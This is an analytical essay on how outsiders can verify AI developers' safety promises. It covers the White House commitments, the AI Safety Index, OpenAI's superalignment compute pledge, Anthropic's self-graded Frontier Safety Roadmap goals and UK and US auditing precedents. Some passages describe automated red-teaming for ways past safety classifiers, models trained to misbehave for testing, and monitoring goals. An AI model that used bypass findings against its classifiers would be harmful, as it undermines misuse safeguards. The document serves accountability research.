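A company earned the point for empowering its teams if it identified such a team and showed that the team had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Meta missed this point, so it scored three out of four on the commitment, or 75 per cent. Those were three of the 20 points it earned overall.

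Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Yet the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation in the encrypted messages. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined the commitment. This kept the scoring consistent, but "protects children" in the table means only that a company has taken at least one step to protect them. Wang and colleagues also question whether commitments this broad mean anything.

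Companies that graded themselves were more generous than Wang and colleagues. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models. Wang and colleagues counted those documents as public reporting, and required something beyond publication for information sharing. Salesforce took credit for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but did not say in its documents whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

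### Why the average differs

The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper gives the average score as 52 per cent on the conference's website, 53 per cent in the preprint and 54 per cent in the final version.

Adding up the scores explains two of the figures. In the preprint's table, the companies score 251 of 480 points, or 52.3 per cent. The results section of the final paper gives an average of 53.3 per cent, which requires 256 points. Three of the five extra points seem to come from protecting model weights, where the average rises from 16.7 to 22.9 per cent, and the other two from sharing information with other companies, where the number of companies credited rises from seven to nine. Neither total rounds to 54 per cent, so that figure is probably a mistake.

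The final paper's average of 22.9 per cent for model weights is inconsistent with the other scores it reports. It still says that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and that none of the others got more than two points out of three. Those five companies could have earned at most ten of the 48 points available, or 21 per cent. The older average of 17 per cent is consistent with these scores.

A difference of one or two percentage points hardly matters to the conclusion that companies had shown about half of what they promised. The choice of average matters more, because counting every indicator equally gives public reporting, with seven indicators, more than three times the weight of reports by outsiders, with two. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead lowers the preprint's average to 48 per cent.

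### Counting missing evidence as failure

The most important choice in the study was to give a score of zero when the researchers found no evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company could receive zero because it had broken the promise, kept it without publishing proof, or published proof that the researchers missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies often remove documents or bury them in their websites.

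There is a good case for the rule. The companies made their promises in public, partly to earn trust, and they decide what to publish. If a scorer gave them the benefit of the doubt, the most secretive company would do as well as the most open one. The rule also gives every company an easy way to improve its score. Secrecy also seems avoidable, because at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights without any obvious harm.

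However, only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish. A company that protected its model weights well without disclosing how would have kept its promise and still scored zero. It might have good reasons not to disclose this, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Some information companies share with governments is also not theirs to release. In these areas the study measures how much companies disclosed, which may be quite different from how well they behaved.

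A reader can recalculate the preprint's scores to see how much they depend on such choices. The middle column below leaves out the three indicators on model weights, where the argument for secrecy is strongest. The last column counts each commitment equally.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Without model weights | Commitments counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 81% | 77% |
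| Google | 77% | 81% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Amazon | 67% | 70% | 61% |
| Meta | 67% | 74% | 63% |

When model weights are left out of the scoring, Google ties with Anthropic, and Meta ties with Microsoft. When all the commitments count equally, Microsoft overtakes Google. In both cases, OpenAI stays first and the top six companies stay ahead of the other ten. The larger gap between these two groups is therefore much more reliable than the order within the top six.

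Wang and colleagues were also generous to companies that made no audio or image models, giving them the points for marking AI-generated content anyway. This is the main reason why that commitment averaged 92 per cent. It also put Cohere, which makes text models, ahead of Adobe, which makes an image generator. Cohere scored 13 out of 30 (43 per cent) and Adobe scored 11 (37 per cent). Without the four indicators for marking content, which don't apply to it, Cohere would have scored 9 out of 26 (35 per cent), behind Adobe.

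A reader could go further and treat every zero as unknown. OpenAI would then have kept between 83 and 100 per cent of its promises, and Apple between 13 and 100 per cent. These ranges accurately reflect what the method can establish, but they overlap too much to show which company behaved better.

The zeros are more useful if they are split into "not done" and "not shown". This needs evidence from outside the companies' publications, and journalists found some after the first year. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Meta's spokesperson said that the company did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, which the commitments mentioned by name. Meta added that it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability. An outsider can reasonably mark the self-copying test as "not done"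 and record Meta's defence beside it. By contrast, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, complained that nobody outside knew the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what they had tested for, so the red-teaming belongs under "not shown".

A company can score a "yes" for a commitment even if its effort is weak. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who runs the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied but excluded important problems, such as ways of tricking a model into helping with misuse. He said OpenAI's scheme left out problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment. Their cut-off was five months later, so the scheme may have changed, or their test may have been easier to pass.

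### The AI Safety Index and the Seoul frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades developers every six months in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' answers to a survey, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes. The six categories were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing a catastrophe for all of humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

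According to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. No company received an A in any category.

The Index grades companies on whether they are doing enough, and a company can keep all its promises without doing enough. Its graders also consider matters the White House commitments do not cover, such as military work, for which they criticised Anthropic. Anthropic's C+ therefore does not mean that it kept a little over half of its promises.

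METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has kept a simpler record for the Seoul commitments by listing the companies that have published a frontier safety policy. By 2025 the list had 12 companies, including ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories. The six signatories missing from it were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Inclusion shows only that a company has published a policy, not that the policy is good, that the company published it by the deadline or that anybody follows it.

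| | Wang and colleagues | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the company shown that it kept its White House promises? | Is the company doing enough about safety? | Has the company published a safety policy? |
| Who decides | The four researchers | Seven outside experts | METR |
| Evidence | Company documents to the end of 2024 | Public information and a survey | Published policies |
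| Type of result | Percentage | Letter grade | Listed or not |

The first two assessments largely agree on the order of the companies they both cover. Both put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top and Meta some way behind, although they differ on the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both assessments depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company that writes well about safety would do well in both, whatever it does in private.

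METR's list shows that xAI had published a policy, but xAI still got an F in the Index. These results are consistent because a company could keep the Seoul promise to publish a framework by publishing a poor one. Outsiders can use METR's list to check whether xAI kept that promise, and the graders' reasons to judge whether its policy is any good.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Index's survey, and at least three of the four received an F. Their silence may have lowered their grades, or they may have had little to report. Mistral, which releases models for anyone to download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the Index did not suit its way of developing them. This objection has some merit, because a company can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have copied it. But if being unable to do this makes the model more dangerous, a safety grade should reflect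 that.

The Index also tracked earlier promises. 민 reports that it found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the risk levels at which they had said they would stop development. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said companies were retreating from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards. A scorer who checked only the current frameworks would miss this, since a company can comply with a rule it has just relaxed. Scorers therefore need to keep the earlier versions on the list, as should have been done with the original climate targets.

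### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

Outsiders can check a promised percentage only if they know the total it is taken from. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping control of AI systems much cleverer than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the team, and over four years the company would devote to the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

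OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though many people understood this as a fifth of all its computing power. The promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and used 400 over the four years, the team would be due 20 units, or 5 per cent of the total used.

It was also unclear whether "secured" covered only the chips that OpenAI was already using or also those that it had a contract to use later. The schedule was not fixed either. OpenAI could have supplied five units a year, or one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Under the second plan, a team that had received only one unit of computing power after a year would have been on schedule. OpenAI could also have counted ordinary safety work on its products towards the total, unless it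 had ruled this out in advance.

This would have mattered less if OpenAI had published the figures. It did not disclose how much computing power it had secured or how much the team used, so outsiders could not calculate the percentage.

Outsiders learned what had happened only when people left. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited several people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

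Most of Fortune's sources were anonymous, and people whose requests had been refused might remember the worst. Nobody published records that would settle the matter. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and once the team was disbanded, it could not use the rest of its share. An outsider should conclude that OpenAI probably did not keep the promise, but note that the evidence came from former insiders and that nothing the company published could have provided it.

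The indicators that Wang and colleagues used could not have detected this. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research, and would have earned it whether the team received 20 per cent of the computing power or 2 per cent. To make the promise checkable, OpenAI would have had to publish the total in July 2023, say which work would count, set an amount for each year and report what the team had used. Outsiders would also have needed a way to confirm the company's figures.

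## Judge safety goals that an AI developer grades itself

OpenAI published no total, schedule or progress report for its promise of computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing safety goals with dates and progress reports, and for several, it also stated how confident it was of success. But it grades the results itself, usually from evidence that nobody outside the company can see. An outsider can still learn a good deal by comparing the original wording of each goal with the company's later report.

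### The February 2026 policy change

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. However, a clause let it relax those protections if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones.

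Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implies a pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

The new policy also introduced two kinds of public document. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards against misuse, policy, and alignment (making sure that models behave as intended). Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress on these goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

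Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement what had gone wrong with the old policy. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest protections alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced.

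Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong action, and that staff may then follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. He thinks a public goal can work without being binding, because a company would be embarrassed to miss it. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate against "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards.

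Embarrassment works only if somebody can tell that the company has missed its goal. Anthropic's employees may be better able to tell than the public, because all full-time staff receive the unredacted Roadmap.

### Reactions to the change

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to a more positive view. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that admitting limits is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They also welcome the Roadmap because near-term goals make it easier to assess the company's plans. But they think dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They object that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides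 what to redact", and suggest that it could at least have promised a minimum amount of staff or money for the goals.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more critical. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but argues that the company still broke promises people had relied on. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He says readers have to trust Anthropic because it can rewrite the plan and decides whether its own safety arguments are good enough.

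People also disagree about how binding the old policy was. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the text had stated clearly when the company would pause, and that whether the company might later change the text was a separate matter. Hubinger may be right about the text, but Habryka's complaint matters more to an outsider, because a company that can withdraw a promise before it falls due can avoid ever missing it.

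Outsiders would have learned a lot from the old promise if a model had clearly crossed a threshold, forcing Anthropic to choose whether to pause. The new goals have less at stake, but several fall due each year, so outsiders get a record to examine.

### The results so far

Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its goals on the Frontier Safety Roadmap itself, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. By 24 November 2026 it had closed seven:

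| Goal and original date | What Anthropic promised | Stated confidence | What it reported | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects, 1 April 2026 | Begin one to three projects and set further goals for each | High | Completed by 2 April, with two projects | The projects' published goals |
| Data retention, 1 April 2026 | An internal report, then a new goal or notice that there would be none | High | Report completed 29 March; no new goal | The notice, but not the report |
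| Isolated research environment, 15 May 2026 | A list of what it would need, with early estimates of cost and time | None | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | A short summary |
| Provable inference, 30 September 2026 | A prototype that links a model's outputs to a particular set of weights | None | "Broadly achieved" | A short summary |
| Roadmap for policymakers, 1 July 2026 | Ambitious proposals for managing AI risks | None | Completed | The whole document |
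| Upholding Claude's Constitution, 1 October 2026 | Regular checks that training and behaviour fit the company's published principles | High or moderate, depending on the part | Retired on 19 October, with some work short of plan | The principles and published test results |
| Internal red-teaming, 1 January 2027 | Match or beat outside participants at finding jailbreaks | Moderate | Completed 6 October 2026 | Summary figures |

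On the company's own account, it achieved six of the seven. The details are more mixed.

### The data-retention report

Some of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention", which means the company does not keep what they send to its models or the replies. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to write a comprehensive internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. It also promised to publish a new goal, or announce that it wasn't setting one, within six weeks of finishing the report.

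Anthropic finished the report three days early. On 5 May it announced that it would set no new goal, because other internal processes would put enough pressure on staff. It also said it was starting a major project to improve retention for certain future models.

Anthropic did what the detailed wording required, but outsiders can't tell whether the report was comprehensive or what it recommended. The log entry would have been the same for a hasty memo as for a thorough study. The second half of the goal was also very easy to meet, since Anthropic could decide either way as long as it announced the decision. The introduction to the goal had promised more, saying that the company would set new Roadmap goals based on the analysis. The Department for Transport's congestion target likewise had a detailed rule that was weaker than the promise above it.

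### Two security projects

The isolated research environment was a small-scale test of how Anthropic could work under extreme security. It would include networks cut off from the outside, limited remote connections and matching physical security. Only Phase 1 had a deadline. That phase required an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September, extending the time allowed from about six weeks to about six months. The company said it preferred to use the staff and resources on a broader programme of security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

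On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It said it had made the inventory, begun implementing the controls listed in it, built prototype environments to test how much the controls would slow its work, and looked at the systems that would take longest to change. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". In the report, Anthropic did not mention the limited remote connections or state that the analysis of costs and timelines was complete.

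Whether this counts as success depends on whether the reader scores only the dated requirement or the whole description. Physical security was part of the project but not clearly part of Phase 1, so Anthropic may have met the dated requirement and, by building prototypes, gone beyond it. A reader who scores the whole description will find at least one part missing. The archive page lists the status as "Completed", without the word "broadly", much as Gordon Brown left out "partly" when he described the Treasury's 87 per cent.

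The other project, provable inference, was to attach a kind of signature to a model's outputs showing which weights had produced them, so that the company could notice if attackers altered a model after training. Anthropic reported a prototype that checks outputs in its working systems, and said a related signing system had already caught one rare, harmless fault. In the same update it renamed the project "inference verification", because it now thought other methods could give enough assurance. This may be a sensible engineering decision, but proving where an output came from is a stricter standard than checking it with high confidence. Outsiders can't tell from the summary which standard the prototype meets.

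### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic screens its models' inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to block dangerous content. Outside participants in its bug bounty look for ways past these classifiers. For its red-teaming goal, Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method that was at least as good at finding them as all the participants combined.

The company tested an automated system on eight questions from the bounty against three generations of classifiers, which gave 24 comparisons with the best human submission. The system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

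Luck is an unlikely explanation. If people and the system were equally likely to do better on each question, the system would have a 1 in 256 chance (0.5^8) of doing better on all eight. This calculation uses eight trials rather than 24 because the comparisons use the same eight questions three times, so they are not independent.

The comparison was still narrower than the goal. Anthropic had promised a method for classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, but it reported results only for the biological ones. It had also promised to match the participants' collective abilities, but the 24 comparisons used only the best single submission. If 100 people each found a different weakness, and the system found one slightly more serious than any of theirs, the system would win, even though the people had together found far more weaknesses that needed fixing.

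Anthropic says it judged its findings more substantial "in aggregate" than those from the bounty, the test it had set in advance. It may therefore have considered the number and variety of weaknesses, but it has published only the summary. To be convincing, the longer article it plans would need to explain how it scored the submissions and whether the system had learned from the human ones before its findings were compared with them.

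### The Constitution goal

Claude's Constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude, its AI model, to behave. The goal had several parts, and the company's final report covers them unevenly:

| Part of the goal | Anthropic's report on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution in step with the one used in training | Done, under wording that it had changed in July |
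| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | Ran the check, then stopped doing so routinely |
| Use interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) to learn more than tests of behaviour alone could show | Included such evidence in all recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models |
| Thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are safe | Done "not as extensively as we had intended" |
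| Publish the findings | Published results in system cards and Risk Reports |

The July change replaced Anthropic's promise to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal update with a promise to do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. If the company changed its internal text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 July, the public version would have been due by 30 May under the first wording and by 29 September under the second. Anthropic called this a clarification. The later wording is clearer, and it makes sense for the public text to describe models in use, but the change can give the company months longer to publish.

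Anthropic stopped the routine check on training data because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat found nothing either. The data may have been fine, making the extra check unnecessary, or the check may have been bad at finding problems. The company could test which explanation is right by planting known problems in a sample and counting how many the check found. Without such a result, outsiders have little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

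Anthropic admitted that it did less testing of its safety arguments than it had planned, which makes the shortfall easier to interpret. The company had intended to try its assessment methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether the methods would catch them. It did some of this work and published the findings. When it set the goal, it had already said that its earlier exercises were too limited to count as thorough.

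Eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would help most with alignment. It did not grade the goal as met or missed. An outsider scoring the goal as originally worded should record it as partly missed and reported, then dropped without a replacement. The company still plans to keep the public Constitution up to date.

### The policy framework

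Anthropic met its policy goal with a document that anyone can read. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator examine their work. The document is dated June 2026, so it appears to have met the 1 July deadline, although Anthropic did not log the goal as complete until 8 July.

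Readers can also compare the framework with Anthropic's original description of it. Anthropic had promised proposals for managing risks "globally", but wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government. It had also described a "regulatory ladder", with stricter requirements as risks grow. Most of the proposed duties apply to every covered developer from the start, though the framework lets governments begin with lighter enforcement and tighten it as models advance, and it sets out several ways to block a dangerous model.

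Readers could reasonably disagree about whether this is ambitious enough, but they can read the text themselves, and anyone who rejected Anthropic's grade could explain why. For the data-retention report or the security prototypes, readers can only accept the grade or withhold judgement.

### How much outsiders can check

The difference between these goals matters more than the company's total of six out of seven. The table includes the five goals that were still open on 24 November:

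| Who could settle whether Anthropic met it | Goals |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The policy framework; the two policy proposals still to come |
| Only someone with access to the company | The start of the security projects; the data-retention report; the isolated environment; provable inference; red-teaming; automated attack investigations; the list of security improvements |
| Nobody, without a more exact rule | The Constitution goal as a whole; "moving toward" full monitoring of AI development |

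Outsiders can fully check one of the seven closed goals. They can check parts of others, such as whether the company announced its decision on data retention or included interpretability results in a system card.

The goals in the middle row are clear enough that an auditor with access to the company's records could determine whether most of them were met. Access would not be enough to judge the goals in the last row, because two auditors with the same records could disagree about whether testing was "thorough" or whether the company had moved far enough.

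The goals also vary greatly in difficulty. Most large AI developers could probably start one security project or write an internal report in six weeks, so meeting the two April goals hardly distinguishes a careful company from a careless one. The red-teaming goal was harder, and Anthropic, which described it as a research problem with uncertain progress, finished nearly three months early. If an outside check confirmed the result, it would be much better evidence of good work than meeting both April goals.

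Anthropic's statements of confidence help readers judge this, but only roughly. "Moderate" could mean 50 per cent or 75, and the company has closed too few goals for readers to compare its forecasts with the results. Anthropic also admits that it fell short in testing safety arguments, which seems to be in the part of the Constitution goal where it had high confidence, since its lower confidence applied to interpretability.

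### Changing the goals

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. This standard is useful but hard to enforce, since a company that is behind can nearly always say, often truthfully, that something else was more important. Anthropic gave that reason for postponing the isolated environment. Outsiders can revisit the explanation in July 2027, when the security improvements it prioritised are due.

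The company has previously relaxed its own rules after failing to meet them. The change log for its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review in which the company admitted completing a round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit. In the same update, it extended the limit to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Both the admission and the reason are plausible.

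Outsiders can use the log to find such things, which is more than most organisations allow. Anthropic keeps the old wording, dates its changes and explains them. It also logged the correction of a mistyped deadline. In October it said that it had not done all the alignment work it had planned, whereas most companies that missed their 2020 climate targets left the failure out of their sustainability reports. Anthropic might have been less frank if it had treated the goals as binding, since an admission would then have done it more harm. That is an advantage of softer goals and supports part of Karnofsky's case.

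Anthropic has been frank about some shortfalls, but that doesn't show it has reported all of them. Outsiders learned about the missing physical security and the lighter testing because the company chose to mention them. The log is a good record of what the company has said, and outsiders can use it to catch contradictions, but they need other evidence to find omissions.

### Whether retired goals still count

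Anthropic can remove a goal from the Roadmap and still rely on the same work elsewhere. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists protections planned for when AI can largely automate AI research. The list still includes systematic alignment assessments that use interpretability and adversarial testing, which is much of what the retired Constitution goal covered. It also includes the ambitious security projects and internal red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounties.

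According to a footnote in the policy, the list summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no separate plans, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic still plans to do the alignment work, even without a date. If the commitment came from the Roadmap, it is unclear what remains of it now that the goal is gone.

The Roadmap suggests that the plan survives. In November, it still listed consistent alignment audits and "other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the things Anthropic expects to have done by the time AI can automate research, which the company thinks could happen as early as 2027. Anthropic may have forgotten to update that section. If it didn't forget, outsiders can hold it to this expectation even though it retired the goal.

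The next Risk Report should help, because the policy requires these reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. If Anthropic lists the Constitution goal only as a change, it will have avoided grading that goal a second time.

### The goals still open

Five goals had no result on 24 November:

| Goal | Due | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | A proposal on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators |
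| Pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | A proposal for dealing with the risks of rapid progress, or an explanation of why there isn't one |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | A system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development, which AI then searches for problems |
| Security improvements | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements |

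The December goal is the easiest to score. Anthropic has said the proposal will cover how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The company meets the goal if it publishes a document on all three by 15 December. The January goal is nearly impossible to miss, because the company could also meet it by explaining why it decided against a proposal. Outsiders would still gain something from the explanation, because if there were no goal, the company could abandon the idea without telling anyone.

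To judge the security improvements, a reader needs to know how many items are on the list and how many count as a strong majority. In October Anthropic added goals on the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, but left the summary's wording unchanged from the June version. The additions probably make the programme more demanding. They could also hide a failure if Anthropic completed the new items and fell behind on the old ones, so it should report the two groups separately.

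The monitoring goal has a different weakness. In the policy, Anthropic plans to "achieve" an "eyes on everything" state, but in the Roadmap's heading it commits only to "moving toward" it. By January, the company could meet the goal in the heading without achieving that state. To prevent this, it could publish the share of critical activities that its records cover now and the share it aims to cover by the deadline.

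### OpenAI's research intern

Self-grading causes similar problems when the goal is a more capable AI system. OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern", and on 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities.

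The definition is more exact than "thorough" testing, but whether a system meets it depends largely on how much help a person may give. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The agents therefore completed less than half of these successful tasks alone, and their share of all attempts must be lower still, because some attempts failed. Human interns need help too, so this does not contradict OpenAI's claim. But unless the company set a limit on intervention beforehand, it could have declared success at almost any level of help.

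OpenAI also has an obvious reason to grade itself generously, since investors and customers will pay for a system that can do research. Anthropic benefits similarly from giving its safety work high grades, though probably less.

A capability claim can be easier for outsiders to test. If OpenAI gives researchers access to the same system, they can set it unpublished tasks that would take a person a few days, record all human help and have other specialists judge the results. They can't test Anthropic's data-retention report this way. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders will be better able to judge whether OpenAI has met it if the company states well before then which tasks will count and how much human help it will allow.

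## Decide who can check what outsiders cannot see

In 2003 a committee of MPs wanted someone independent to check the British government's claims to have met its own targets, and the Treasury refused. The National Audit Office already reviewed the systems that produced the figures, but not the results. AI developers and their regulators now face a similar decision about independent checks, because for most of the safety goals on which Anthropic has graded itself, only someone with access to the company could settle whether it met them.

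### The dispute over auditing targets

Lord Sharman first recommended auditing departments' performance data in a 2001 report on accountability in central government, according to Public Finance. In July 2002 an MP asked the Treasury whether the National Audit Office would determine if departments had met their targets. Paul Boateng replied that departments were responsible for reporting their own progress, and that the government had invited the head of the audit office to validate the systems behind the figures (Hansard, 2002).

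Validating a system is a weaker check than confirming a result. Suppose a hospital has good software, trained clerks and a clear definition of waiting time. An auditor could approve all three in March, and a manager could still alter 50 records in April. To catch the manager, the auditor would have to compare a sample of the records with a second source, such as the hospital's letters to patients.

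Tony Wright's committee made independent validation one of its main demands in July 2003. Wright thought it was the best way to answer doubts about the data and would make the targets more credible. In the Commons the following February, he cited the dispute over how many of the 1998 targets the government had met as an example of why validation was needed (Hansard, 2004).

The National Audit Office supported checking every ministry's results in principle but did not want to start at once. Its spokesman said the work would be a "major undertaking", impossible within the office's budget, and that Parliament would have to provide the money, according to Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003). The office also wanted to finish examining the data systems first. This order made sense because an auditor can't confirm a result that nobody has measured properly. The office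 later found good data systems behind many targets, but the systems behind others did not manage all the significant risks to the data's reliability.

The Treasury replied in November that the existing scrutiny was adequate. Its minister Ruth Kelly told MPs that the audit office would validate each data system at least once during the life of the targets, and that many of the figures for the Treasury's own economic targets were National Statistics (Hansard). The second point was a good one, since a minister can't easily alter the official growth figures. But it was much less reassuring for targets on waiting times or response times, because those figures often came from the organisations being judged. A single check in three years could also miss later problems.

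An audit alone would not have ended the dispute over the 1998 targets, because someone would still have had to decide whether "partly met" counted as success.

The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, later proposed that auditors check the data and that parliamentary committees be required to assess each department against its targets every year. Public Finance's *Whitehall targets not credible, says SMF* (2005) reports that many of the committees' chairs would have welcomed more powers and money, but did not want anyone to prescribe how they spent their time.

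### Reviews that American agencies skipped

Some organisations will ignore a legal duty to review their own performance if nobody enforces it. The Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024 requires US agencies to review their progress towards their strategic goals every year, identify the goals at risk and publish a summary of the results. In June 2026 GAO reported on four agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had carried out a review in 2025, but the State Department, the Treasury and the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, had not.

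The three agencies gave different reasons. State Department officials said they had been busy with a reorganisation, and that reviews of contracts and foreign aid had served a similar purpose. The Treasury had instead worked on its next strategic plan, to which about 80 of its leaders contributed. General Services Administration officials said the White House budget office had told them not to carry out a review, but they gave GAO no document to support this.

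Thorough written procedures did not ensure that a review took place. The Treasury's covered 13 of the Act's 15 requirements and Homeland Security's covered 12, but only Homeland Security had carried out a review.

The budget office's guidance to agencies fully covered 10 of the 15 requirements. It also allowed them, in the year a new president takes over, not to report results for the previous administration's goals if those goals no longer fit the new one's priorities. GAO said this was wrong because the Act requires agencies to report their results every year. The exception would apply when targets are most likely to disappear. An agency could use it to drop the goals it was missing, and readers would see only the rest.

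GAO sent questions to the budget office in December 2025 and March 2026 and had received no answers by June. It made seven recommendations. The four agencies agreed with theirs, the budget office did not comment, and GAO lists all seven as open. GAO is independent of the agencies and has far more access than the public, but it can only recommend, so if the State Department skips another review, Congress has to decide whether to act.

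GAO's reviews have led to changes, though slowly. By June 2026 the budget office had acted on 14 of GAO's 17 earlier recommendations about goals shared between agencies. Congress also wrote into the 2024 Act many of the practices GAO had identified in 2015 and 2021. A checker without the power to give orders can therefore have influence if somebody with that power reads its work.

### Whether anybody acts on the results

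British MPs could question ministers about their targets but seldom did. Talbot and Johnson examined the work of seven departmental committees between 2002 and 2005. The committees' annual reports mentioned 47 of the 270 targets for which data were available, or 17 per cent. Of their 156 other reports, 36 referred to Public Service Agreements, usually only in passing.

The MPs and committee officials who answered a survey said they lacked the resources for proper scrutiny and that the data were insufficient to judge performance. Both groups liked the idea of a yearly assessment by the National Audit Office. One official said it would let committees concentrate on areas of concern. An audit might therefore have led to more scrutiny. But some MPs had little interest in the targets, and one called them a "management gimmick", so these MPs might not have read better evidence either.

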